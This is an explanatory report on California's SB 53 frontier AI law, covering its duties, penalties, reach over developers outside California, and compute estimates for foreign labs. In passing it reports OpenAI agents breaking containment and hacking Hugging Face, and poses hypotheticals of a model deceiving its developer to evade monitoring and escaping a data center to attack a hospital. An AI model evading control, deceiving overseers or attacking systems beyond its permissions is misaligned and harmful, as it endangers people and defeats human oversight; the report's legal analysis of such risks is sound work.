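# How far California's SB 53 reaches frontier AI developers in other states and abroad

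## What SB 53 requires and who enforces it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires the companies that build the largest AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, report serious incidents to the state, and leave their safety staff free to raise concerns. It does not require a license or official approval to release a model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

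California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to the Governor of California's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The other 18 are based elsewhere, but people in California can use a model over the internet wherever its developer is based. Whether SB 53 binds developers outside the state depends first on what the statute requires and of whom.

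### From the veto to the statute

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both SB 53 and its larger predecessor, SB 1047, which passed both chambers in 2024 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state Attorney General and keep the ability to switch off their models. It would also have required outside audits, banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and set penalties starting at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

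Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 53* (2025), he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He did not object to a state acting alone, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it was based on evidence.

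To gather evidence, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies design their own safety practices but must disclose what they do, and others have the means to check. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill along those lines (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

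Legislators then scaled back the bill in response to industry opposition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments before the final votes raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

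People who follow SB 53 closely disagree about how much verification remains in the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an approach that lets government bodies check companies' claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group ARI, found no systematic way to check compliance and expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text better supports ARI's view. Developers must send the state certain reports, but SB 53 itself gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or audit its claims.

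### Which developers and models the law covers

Five definitions in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code determine who has which obligations under SB 53. The wording here follows the chaptered text (the version filed as law), as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The European Union's AI Act sets its default threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth as much.

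A *frontier developer* is a person (including a company) who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, using or intending to use that much computing power. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the day a training run starts, before the model is ready to sell.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An *affiliate* is a person who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. The revenue need not come from AI, so if a supermarket chain owns a small laboratory, the chain's sales count toward the laboratory's total.

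A developer *deploys* a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Making it available mainly for development or evaluation of the model does not count.

None of these definitions mentions California or any other place. While the bill was pending, foreign laboratories came up in a debate about company size. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote to the legislature that a revenue threshold would miss small firms with powerful models, and they gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The governor's own working group had already given the same warning with the same example. The legislature kept the threshold, but it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Only the legislature can adopt those updates.

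### The duties

Most of the duties concern *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

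| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework"; review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report, due by the time the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | Website, a way for people to make contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the part outside evaluators played, and other steps taken under the framework |
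| Use of models inside the company | None | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Nothing further |
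| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk | No materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No rule, contract or retaliation that stops safety staff from disclosing serious dangers or violations; notice to those staff of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |

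The framework is the core of the law for large developers. It must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), and how it would respond to an incident. The statute does not specify how developers must do any of this. They write their own rules and must then follow them, so a less ambitious framework gives a company less to violate. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish if they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

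SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. Three of the four kinds of *critical safety incident* require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals model weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California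 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The duties also begin at different times, which matters for developers outside California. Only the transparency report requirement depends on deployment. A large developer that has released nothing must still publish a framework and submit summaries of its internal-use assessments, and any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident even if the model was never released.

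State officials want to go further than SB 53. In September 2026, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which told agencies to work on mandatory independent verification, auditors inside the companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The state announced its next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The Attorney General and a state senator have also put forward a bill to slow AI development itself, CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. These measures remain proposals. The legislature did pass two laws on AI auditing in 2026, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026), so SB 53 remains the law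 that binds frontier developers.

### The penalty and who can sue

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty for large frontier developers only, of up to $1 million per violation depending on the violation's severity. They are liable if they fail to publish or transmit a document the law requires, make a forbidden false or misleading statement, fail to report an incident, or fail to comply with their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation.

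Only the Attorney General can recover the penalty, and only by bringing a civil action. Competitors, cities and members of the public cannot sue for it. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but cannot fine anyone. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must meet all the requirements in the middle column of the table but faces no civil penalty under this section for ignoring them, which will matter for some of the smaller laboratories abroad.

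SB 53's whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, apply to frontier developers of every size, and let employees bring their own lawsuits. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed protection for contractors. A court can order a developer to stop retaliating while the case is pending and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. If an employee shows that unlawful retaliation contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

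### Four questions about a company outside California

SB 53 can "apply" to a company outside California in four senses, and a company can fall under the law in one sense but not another. Larkfield, a hypothetical company in Toronto, has no office, staff or money in California. It trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, had $800 million in revenue last year, sells access to the model over the internet, and has never published a safety framework.

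*Coverage by the text* concerns whether the statute's words apply to Larkfield. Read literally, they do, because the company exceeds both thresholds and the definitions don't depend on location. A court might still read them more narrowly, since California courts presume that a statute does not regulate conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

*Constitutional power* is a separate matter, since a state can write a law it has no right to apply. The US Constitution limits California's power over commerce with other states and foreign nations, and a state law must give way if it interferes with the federal government's foreign relations. A Texas company with the same model and revenue as Larkfield would raise no foreign-relations problem, so California might have power over that company but not over Larkfield. SB 53 allows for that outcome by providing that if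 a court strikes down one application of the act, the others stand.

Personal jurisdiction, a court's power over the defendant, depends on Larkfield's own dealings with California. Thousands of paying subscribers in Los Angeles would give the Attorney General a good argument that a California court can hear the case. That argument would be much weaker if Larkfield turned Californian customers away, although the company would still meet the statute's definitions.

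The last step is *collection*. Even if the Attorney General won a $1 million judgment against Larkfield, the company might have nothing in California to seize. The Attorney General would then have to ask an Ontario court for help, but one country's courts need not enforce another's penalties. Larkfield could leave the penalty unpaid for years, while a rival that had the same model and committed the same violation would have to pay if it kept money in a San Francisco bank.

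## Whether the statute covers developers outside California

SB 53's definitions depend on what a developer has trained and how much it earns, not on where its computers are or whom it serves. Read literally, the act covers a developer in Hangzhou as fully as one in San Francisco. A California court would probably read it more narrowly, because courts presume that state law doesn't apply to conduct outside the state. Under that narrower reading, how much of the act binds a developer based in another US state or abroad would vary from duty to duty.

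### Traces of place in the text

A few provisions refer to particular governments, and most seem written with American companies in mind. The chaptered text that GovBuddy reproduces lets a developer redact published documents to protect US national security or comply with US federal or state law. A Chinese developer would have no matching permission to redact what its own government forbade it to publish. Similarly, the new whistleblower rules protect employees who take concerns outside the company to California's Attorney General or "a federal authority", but not to a regulator in London or Beijing.

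The closest thing to a territorial clause is in those same whistleblower rules, which let an employee seek an injunction in the superior court (California's trial court) of any county where the violation allegedly occurred or where the employer "resides or transacts business". But that provision determines which court hears the case, not which employers have duties.

One provision gives weak support to the reading that the statute covers developers outside California. When an incident threatens lives, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which need not be a Californian one. That wording would suit an accident in Shanghai, but it would equally suit a San Francisco company whose model causes harm in Nevada.

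### How other laws state their reach

Legislators who want to tie a technology law to a place have plenty of wording to borrow, much of it Californian.

| Law | Subject | Link to a place |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 (2024) | Disclosure of the data used to train generative AI | The system is "made publicly available to Californians for use" |
| California's SB 942 (2024) | Labels and detection tools for AI-generated content | The system is "publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state" |
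| California Consumer Privacy Act (2018) | Personal data of California residents | The company "does business in the State of California" |
| California's SB 253 (2023) | Disclosure of greenhouse gas emissions by companies with revenue above $1 billion | The company "does business in California" and was formed under US federal or state law |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Safety of frontier models | The model is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state" |
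| European Union's AI Act (2024) | General-purpose AI models, among other systems | The provider places the model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based |
| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | None |

California's legislators had several of these clauses available as models. SB 942 is in the chapter of the Business and Professions Code just before SB 53's. The official summary of SB 53 begins with a description of AB 2013 that includes the words about Californians. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California's passed SB 53. Amendments in 2026 rebuilt much of the New York act on SB 53's model, so the useful comparison is the June 2025 text, whose clause California could have copied but didn't.

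California law has no standard test for "doing business in California" that a court could assume SB 53 shares. SB 253 excludes companies formed under foreign law. If SB 53 had the same clause, it wouldn't cover a developer incorporated in Toronto or Hangzhou, even one with millions of Californian customers. The privacy act doesn't exclude foreign companies or define doing business, but it exempts the handling of data when every part of the commercial conduct takes place "wholly outside of California". The state's tax code does define doing business, starting from "any transaction for the purpose of financial or pecuniary gain or profit", which fits subscriptions better than free downloads.

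SB 53 lacks the limiting clause found in similar California statutes, and this omission supports two opposite inferences. California courts often reason that when legislators use a phrase in one statute and leave it out of a similar one, they intended a different result. That would suggest SB 53 reaches further than the similar statutes. But the legislature has expressly extended other laws beyond the state's borders. Since 2024, for example, California has treated most agreements not to compete with a former employer as unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". SB 53 has no such language, which suggests a narrower reach. Because the text neither limits nor extends the act's reach, a court would turn to the act's history and the courts' default rule about territory.

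### What Wiener and the committees said

SB 53 is often described as a law for companies doing business in California, a description that probably comes from the debate over SB 1047. Y Combinator, a startup investor, had argued that AI work would leave the state because companies elsewhere would avoid that bill's burdens. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that SB 1047 "applies to any developer doing business in California, regardless of where they're located" and compared it to the state's data privacy laws. That August, OpenAI also predicted that companies would leave (Fortune, 2024), and Wiener again answered that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

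SB 1047 contained no such words. In a letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) noted that the bill did not require developers to do business in California, deal with Californians "or interact with the state in any way". The firm therefore concluded that the bill would not regulate conduct outside California, and that developers could avoid it by moving. NVCA (2024), an investors' group, made a similar assumption when it warned of "risks posed by models developed outside California's jurisdiction".

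Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, opposed the bill and wanted it to look both harmful and easy to escape. Still, it read the text correctly, and its reading also applies to SB 53, which likewise defines a developer by what it trains. But its conclusion goes too far, because selling access to a model in Los Angeles is conduct in California. A company that moved its headquarters to Austin and kept its Californian customers could therefore still have duties in California.

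Committee staff wrote less about outside companies than the two sides did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the earlier bill, defined a developer without reference to location but described the proposed state office as overseeing "the development of advanced AI in the state". A year later, the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) used computing power and revenue to explain who would have to comply. Its examples of modern frontier models included the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, so staff knew that the frontier extended to China, but they were illustrating a technical term rather than listing the companies the law would bind. They also listed 13 significant ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill, none of which concerned location.

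Wiener's letter is the clearest statement in this history, but it is among the least useful in court. He wrote it about a different bill and addressed it to two investment firms, and California judges give little weight to one legislator's understanding of a bill unless colleagues had it before them when they voted. The committee analyses carry more authority, but on who must comply they give only two numerical thresholds. A court could read those thresholds as applying everywhere or only to conduct the state ordinarily governs.

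### The presumption against extraterritoriality

By default, California statutes don't govern events outside the state. In *North Alaska Salmon v. Pillsbury* (1916), one of the cases Andreessen Horowitz cited, the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's workers' compensation law to an injury in Alaska. The court held that an intention to govern events outside the state must be "clearly expressed or reasonably to be inferred" from a statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history. The legislature therefore doesn't have to say explicitly that a law applies outside California, but there must be good evidence that it intended the law to.

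In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona sought unpaid overtime from Oracle, a software company then headquartered in California. They sometimes traveled to California to teach customers. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered the full days they worked in California, but that they could not use California's unfair competition law to claim unpaid federal overtime for work in other states. The instructors argued that Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay them overtime. The court answered that a mistaken pay policy broke no law by itself, and that the unlawful act was the failure to pay for the work, which took place in other states.

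The rule does not apply when the unlawful conduct happens inside the state, even if the people it harms are outside. In *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), investors accused a San Jose graphics hardware maker of inflating its share price with false statements. The securities statute banned such manipulation "in this state" and gave a remedy to anyone who traded at the distorted price. The company wanted to limit that remedy to people who had traded in California. The court refused because the alleged manipulation had occurred in California.

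Under the two decisions, where the regulated conduct takes place matters more than the company's address. That place is hard to identify for SB 53 because most violations are omissions, such as failing to publish a framework or send a report. The Attorney General could argue that failing to send a required report to a California office is a failure that occurs in California. A court should be wary of this argument, because it would let any state extend its laws to anyone in the world by requiring them to send it reports.

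A better approach is to look at the activity that triggers the duty. The California Supreme Court did something like this in *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), about pilots and flight attendants who spent much of their working time outside any one state. The court had to decide what connection to California a worker needs for the state's pay slip rules to apply. It held that the rules cover workers who do most of their work in California, and those who do most of their work in no single state but have their base of operations in California. A different labor rule might call for a different connection. SB 53 has at least six kinds of duty, and a court need not give them all the same territorial limit.

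Two general provisions of SB 53 could be used to argue against the presumption. Section 5 requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and some of the purposes in the legislature's findings look global. One is to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and warn the public of serious risks, and a law that ignored foreign laboratories would track only part of the frontier. Another finding is that "not all developers" provide adequate reports. But the findings begin with California's own companies and universities, describe AI's benefits for Californians and the state's economy, and do not mention developers in other states or abroad. An instruction to read a law liberally helps when its purpose is clear and its wording is awkward, but it is weak evidence that the legislature meant to regulate foreign laboratories.

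The severability clause supports a broad reading even less. It lets a court strike down only the applications that exceed the state's power, which answers the objection that a broad reading would put the whole statute at risk. But the presumption against extraterritoriality concerns what the statute means in the first place, and if SB 53 never covered a company in Toronto, there is no application to sever. Such clauses are also so common in Californian legislation that their presence is little evidence of how far any one act was meant to reach.

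### Three ways to read SB 53

A *worldwide reading* applies the definitions as written, so everyone who trains a frontier model has SB 53's duties. The text directly supports this reading. So does a comparison with SB 942 and AB 2013, because the legislature left out of SB 53 limits it had recently used in those laws for similar companies. The subject of catastrophic AI risk also plausibly implies a reach beyond the state, since a model that designs a weapon or escapes its developer's control can hurt Californians wherever its developer trained it, even if the developer never offered it to anyone.

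The presumption against extraterritoriality is the main obstacle to reading the statute as worldwide, because it exists for broadly worded statutes that don't mention territory. It would also be odd to require a laboratory in Hangzhou with no Californian customers, staff or computers to send a Californian emergency office regular summaries of its internal risk assessments. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to Senator Scott Wiener. If each state applied its law worldwide, the laboratory could owe reports to three state governments before it had sold anything in the United States. Judges generally prefer an interpretation that avoids constitutional doubt, and the worldwide reading raises considerable doubt.

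A *doing-business reading* would apply the whole act to any frontier developer that does business in California and none of it to other developers. This reading matches what Wiener told companies about SB 1047 and resembles tests that large companies already apply under the privacy act. It is also practical, because a developer would only have to determine once whether it does business in the state to know whether it needs a framework, a reporting system and a whistleblower channel. Splitting those duties by location would be awkward, since a company normally uses the same safety policy for a model in every state.

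A court adopting this reading would have to add words that the legislature used in other laws but left out of this one. The reading also fits badly with *Sullivan*, where the California Supreme Court refused to apply the unfair competition law to work Oracle's instructors did outside the state, even though Oracle did extensive business in California. A company's presence in the state doesn't bring everything it does under California law. Under this reading, a Japanese carmaker that sold cars in San Diego and trained a frontier model only to run its factories in Nagoya would owe California reports about those factories. Yet a developer that gave its model away to millions of Californians might owe nothing, if giving software away didn't count as business.

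A *local-conduct reading* would apply each duty only where the relevant conduct has some Californian element, such as offering the model to people in the state. This reading follows most closely from *Sullivan* and *Diamond Multimedia*, and *Ward* gives a method for identifying the required connection for each provision. Courts would not have to invent a definition of a covered company. SB 53 would also reach many developers outside the state, because nearly every commercial developer wants Californian customers. Larkfield, the hypothetical Toronto company that sells access to its model over the internet, would have to publish a transparency report if it offered a new model in Los Angeles.

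This reading leaves a gap in the most ambitious part of the act, its coverage of training and internal use. SB 53 covers these activities because a dangerous model can cause harm before anyone buys it, but they may have no connection to California. Andreessen Horowitz made a related complaint that SB 1047 regulated developers "even if they never commercialize or sell their AI model publicly". The reading also leaves developers less certain of their duties. Still, it is the most likely of the three readings to prevail in a California court, since it respects the presumption without making the act's broad definitions pointless. Those definitions would still determine which developers are large enough to have duties, though each developer's specific duties would depend on where its conduct took place.

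### Four hard cases

Suppose that each developer below is large enough for every duty in the act. On a local-conduct reading, the likely results are these.

| Duty | Trained in Texas, sold in California | Trained in Hangzhou, released as open weights | Used only inside a company abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Applies | Arguable | Does not apply, because the developer never deploys the model |
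| Safety framework | Probably applies once sales in California begin | Arguable | Does not apply |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Doubtful | Unlikely | Does not apply |
| Critical safety incident reports | Apply to incidents that affect California; doubtful for others | Probably apply only to incidents that affect California | Apply, if at all, only to incidents that affect California |
| Ban on false statements | Applies to statements aimed at Californians | Applies to statements aimed at Californians | Unlikely to apply |

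The easiest of these cases is the model trained in Texas and sold in California. Giving a customer in Fresno access to the model is deployment in California, which triggers the transparency report requirement wherever the company trained the model. The ban on false statements is nearly as easy to apply when the company makes its safety claims to Californian customers. In *Norwest Mortgage v. Superior Court* (1999), a California appeal court refused to extend the state's unfair competition law to borrowers in other states who complained of conduct in other states, but it left Californian borrowers free to use that law against the same lender, which was based in Iowa.

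It is harder to say when the duty to have a framework begins for a developer outside California. Under the text, a large developer needs one from the day it starts training. But a Texan company that is still training its first frontier model, and hasn't offered it to anyone, has done nothing in California on which to base the duty. The duty would more naturally begin when the company first offers the model to Californians. From then on, a court could reasonably require a framework for the model it sells there, even though most of the safety work happens in Texas. Requiring summaries of how the company uses its models inside its Texan offices would be harder to justify, because selling one model in California doesn't move that internal work into the state.

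Whether a developer must report an incident that happens outside California could depend on the model involved. If a model deceives its developer in Austin and shows a flaw that the version sold in Los Angeles shares, the Attorney General can point to a danger to Californians. The company has the better argument against reporting if the incident involves an experimental model that was never released outside the company.

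The Hangzhou model has *open weights*, meaning that the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run. This counts as deployment under SB 53, because outsiders can use and copy the model, but it is uncertain whether the developer has deployed it in California. Under AB 2013, the free public download would be enough, because it is available to Californians and that law applies whether or not users pay. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that it posted a file in China and that Californians chose to download it. The Attorney General would answer that the developer offered the file to everyone, including Californians, and did nothing to exclude them. An English-language release page or a paid service for American users would strengthen the Attorney General's case.

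There may be nobody but the original developer to hold responsible. A cloud company in San Francisco that hosts the Hangzhou model, or a startup in Oakland that runs an unmodified copy, does not become a frontier developer by doing so, because it didn't train the model. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on operators of large computing clusters, including identifying customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. This would have given California some information about an outside developer that rented computers in the state. SB 53 has no equivalent, so its success with open weights depends on reaching the original developer.

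A model that a company abroad keeps entirely to itself falls outside the transparency report requirement on every reading. The other duties apply to it on a worldwide reading. On a doing-business reading, they apply only if the company sells something in California, even an unrelated product. On a local-conduct reading, almost nothing applies unless the danger reaches California. If the model escaped from a data center in Seoul and attacked a hospital in Sacramento, killing patients, the harm would occur in California even though the training and the loss of control happened elsewhere. *Diamond Multimedia* doesn't resolve this case because it involved conduct inside the state and some harm outside it. A court might well require the company to report the attack, particularly since the statute's purpose is to warn the authorities quickly. It could do so without requiring the company to have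 filed risk summaries during the previous year.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, and California courts have often looked to where the work was done when deciding whether that code applies. The bill defines a covered employee by responsibilities, not location, so its wording includes a safety researcher in Seattle or Beijing. But a researcher who works in Seattle for a Texas developer has no connection to California on which to base a claim. Andreessen Horowitz cited *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020) for the point that California's labor law did not cover a nonresident's work in other states even though she periodically worked in California. Similar reasoning would exclude a researcher in Beijing whose Chinese employer dismissed her there.

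The Seattle researcher has a better claim if her employer is in San Francisco and her managers there decide to dismiss her for writing to the Attorney General. In *Sullivan*, the decision at headquarters wasn't itself unlawful. Under SB 53, retaliation is the unlawful act, and these managers would have retaliated in California. A court could still hold that the rules protect only people who work in the state, but *Sullivan* doesn't require that result. A researcher who works from home in Oakland for a Hangzhou developer probably has the full protection of the act, because she works in California.

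### Pending bills

Attorney General Rob Bonta supports the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill to slow AI development that Senator Josh Becker announced in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* (December 2026). The bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly, independently verified figures on how they divide their computing power, and would let the Office of Emergency Services limit the share used to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, with limits that the office would adjust every quarter.

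Neither account describes a territorial clause. Data Governance Signal mentions developers "operating in California", but only in its own advice to companies, and does not attribute the phrase to the bill. If the bill has no such clause, the omission would matter more here than in SB 53. Selling a model in California gives the state a connection to a report about that model. A limit on computing power governs the training itself, which may take place in a data center in Texas or China long before anyone in California can use the model. Legislators who want such a limit to apply outside the state would be wise to say so expressly. The same is true of a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which state senators proposed on 7 December in a package of bills described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

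The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53's definitions could also lead to a territorial clause. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this, but it isn't required to consider where developers are located. It could still raise location, since its tasks include comparing SB 53 with thresholds in federal and international rules.

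A short amendment could remove much of the doubt. If the legislature copied AB 2013 and covered only developers that make a model available to Californians, SB 53 would clearly reach a Hangzhou developer that released open weights. But it would then exempt any developer that used its models only internally, even one with its offices and computers in San Francisco, and SB 53's rules on internal use exist for such developers. A clause like New York's, which covers models developed or deployed in the state, would include the San Francisco developer but still leave out one that trained and used its model only in Seoul.

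## Which outside developers meet the compute and revenue thresholds

Six of ten leading developers based outside California far exceed SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. According to publicly available figures, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which became part of SpaceX in 2026, is the only one of the ten above the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The same figures show no Chinese developer above it, although ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may now be training a model that large. For Chinese laboratories, SB 53 therefore matters more for models being trained or planned than for those people can already download.

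### Estimating training compute

Developers rarely publish the number of operations they used, so outsiders estimate it. The usual approximation for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameters should change. Many recent models send each token through only a few of their internal sub-networks, so only the parameters in use count. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

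According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying the active parameters by the training tokens and by six gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 3.2 × 10^26, about three times the threshold.

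Moonshot, a Beijing startup, reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its K2 model has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 operations. The compute used to train its successor, Kimi K3, is harder to estimate because *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a summary of Moonshot's own account, gives 104.2 billion active parameters but no token count. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly ten times as many as K2. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

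Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Moonshot had access to 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips through the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to The Next Web, but Hopper chips vary widely in speed. At 40% of their peak speed in the usual 16-bit format, 20,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about five months, while the same number of H20s, which Nvidia slowed down for export to China, would take more than two and a half years. The chip count is therefore little help in judging whether Moonshot met the compute threshold without the chip model and the dates of the run.

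When neither method works, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one older DeepSeek model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. A model estimated at 5 × 10^25 operations from benchmarks alone could therefore be above or below California's threshold.

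### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add

SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at tasks and use the scores to adjust its parameters. Each token takes roughly eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have needed about 230 trillion reinforcement learning tokens to reach the threshold, seven times the number in its original training text, and it is very unlikely that DeepSeek used that many. Reinforcement learning matters much more to a developer whose original run used 9 × 10^25 operations, because another 11% would take it over the threshold.

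SB 53 is unclear about whether the compute used to train specialist models counts toward the total for a model trained to imitate them. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Moonshot did the same for K3 with nine specialists. The statute counts compute used for modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and a developer could argue that the work on the specialists modified different models from the one it released. The Attorney General could respond that all of that compute went into the final model. If each of nine specialists took 5% as much compute as the original training run, counting them would add 45% to that run's total.

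Training on the outputs of a competitor's model, a practice known as distillation, adds much less to a developer's compute total. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. Even if they did, the operations Anthropic used for Claude wouldn't count toward their totals, because the definition covers only computing that the developer itself used. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found weak evidence that distillation could cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold. A laboratory that relied on it could approach the frontier in ability while staying well under the threshold.

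Failed runs and experiments don't count either, since the definition adds up only the computing behind one model. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research computing at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. A laboratory could therefore use more than 10^26 operations in a year without having trained a frontier model.

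A company also doesn't become a frontier developer by modifying someone else's frontier model, unless it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, an American coding startup, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Even if a future Kimi model crossed the threshold, using it this way wouldn't bring Cursor under SB 53.

### The claim that no model has crossed 10^26

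Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the compute threshold. xAI released that model in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 and lists it as the largest known training run. These estimates contradict Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which says that no current model meets the threshold and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

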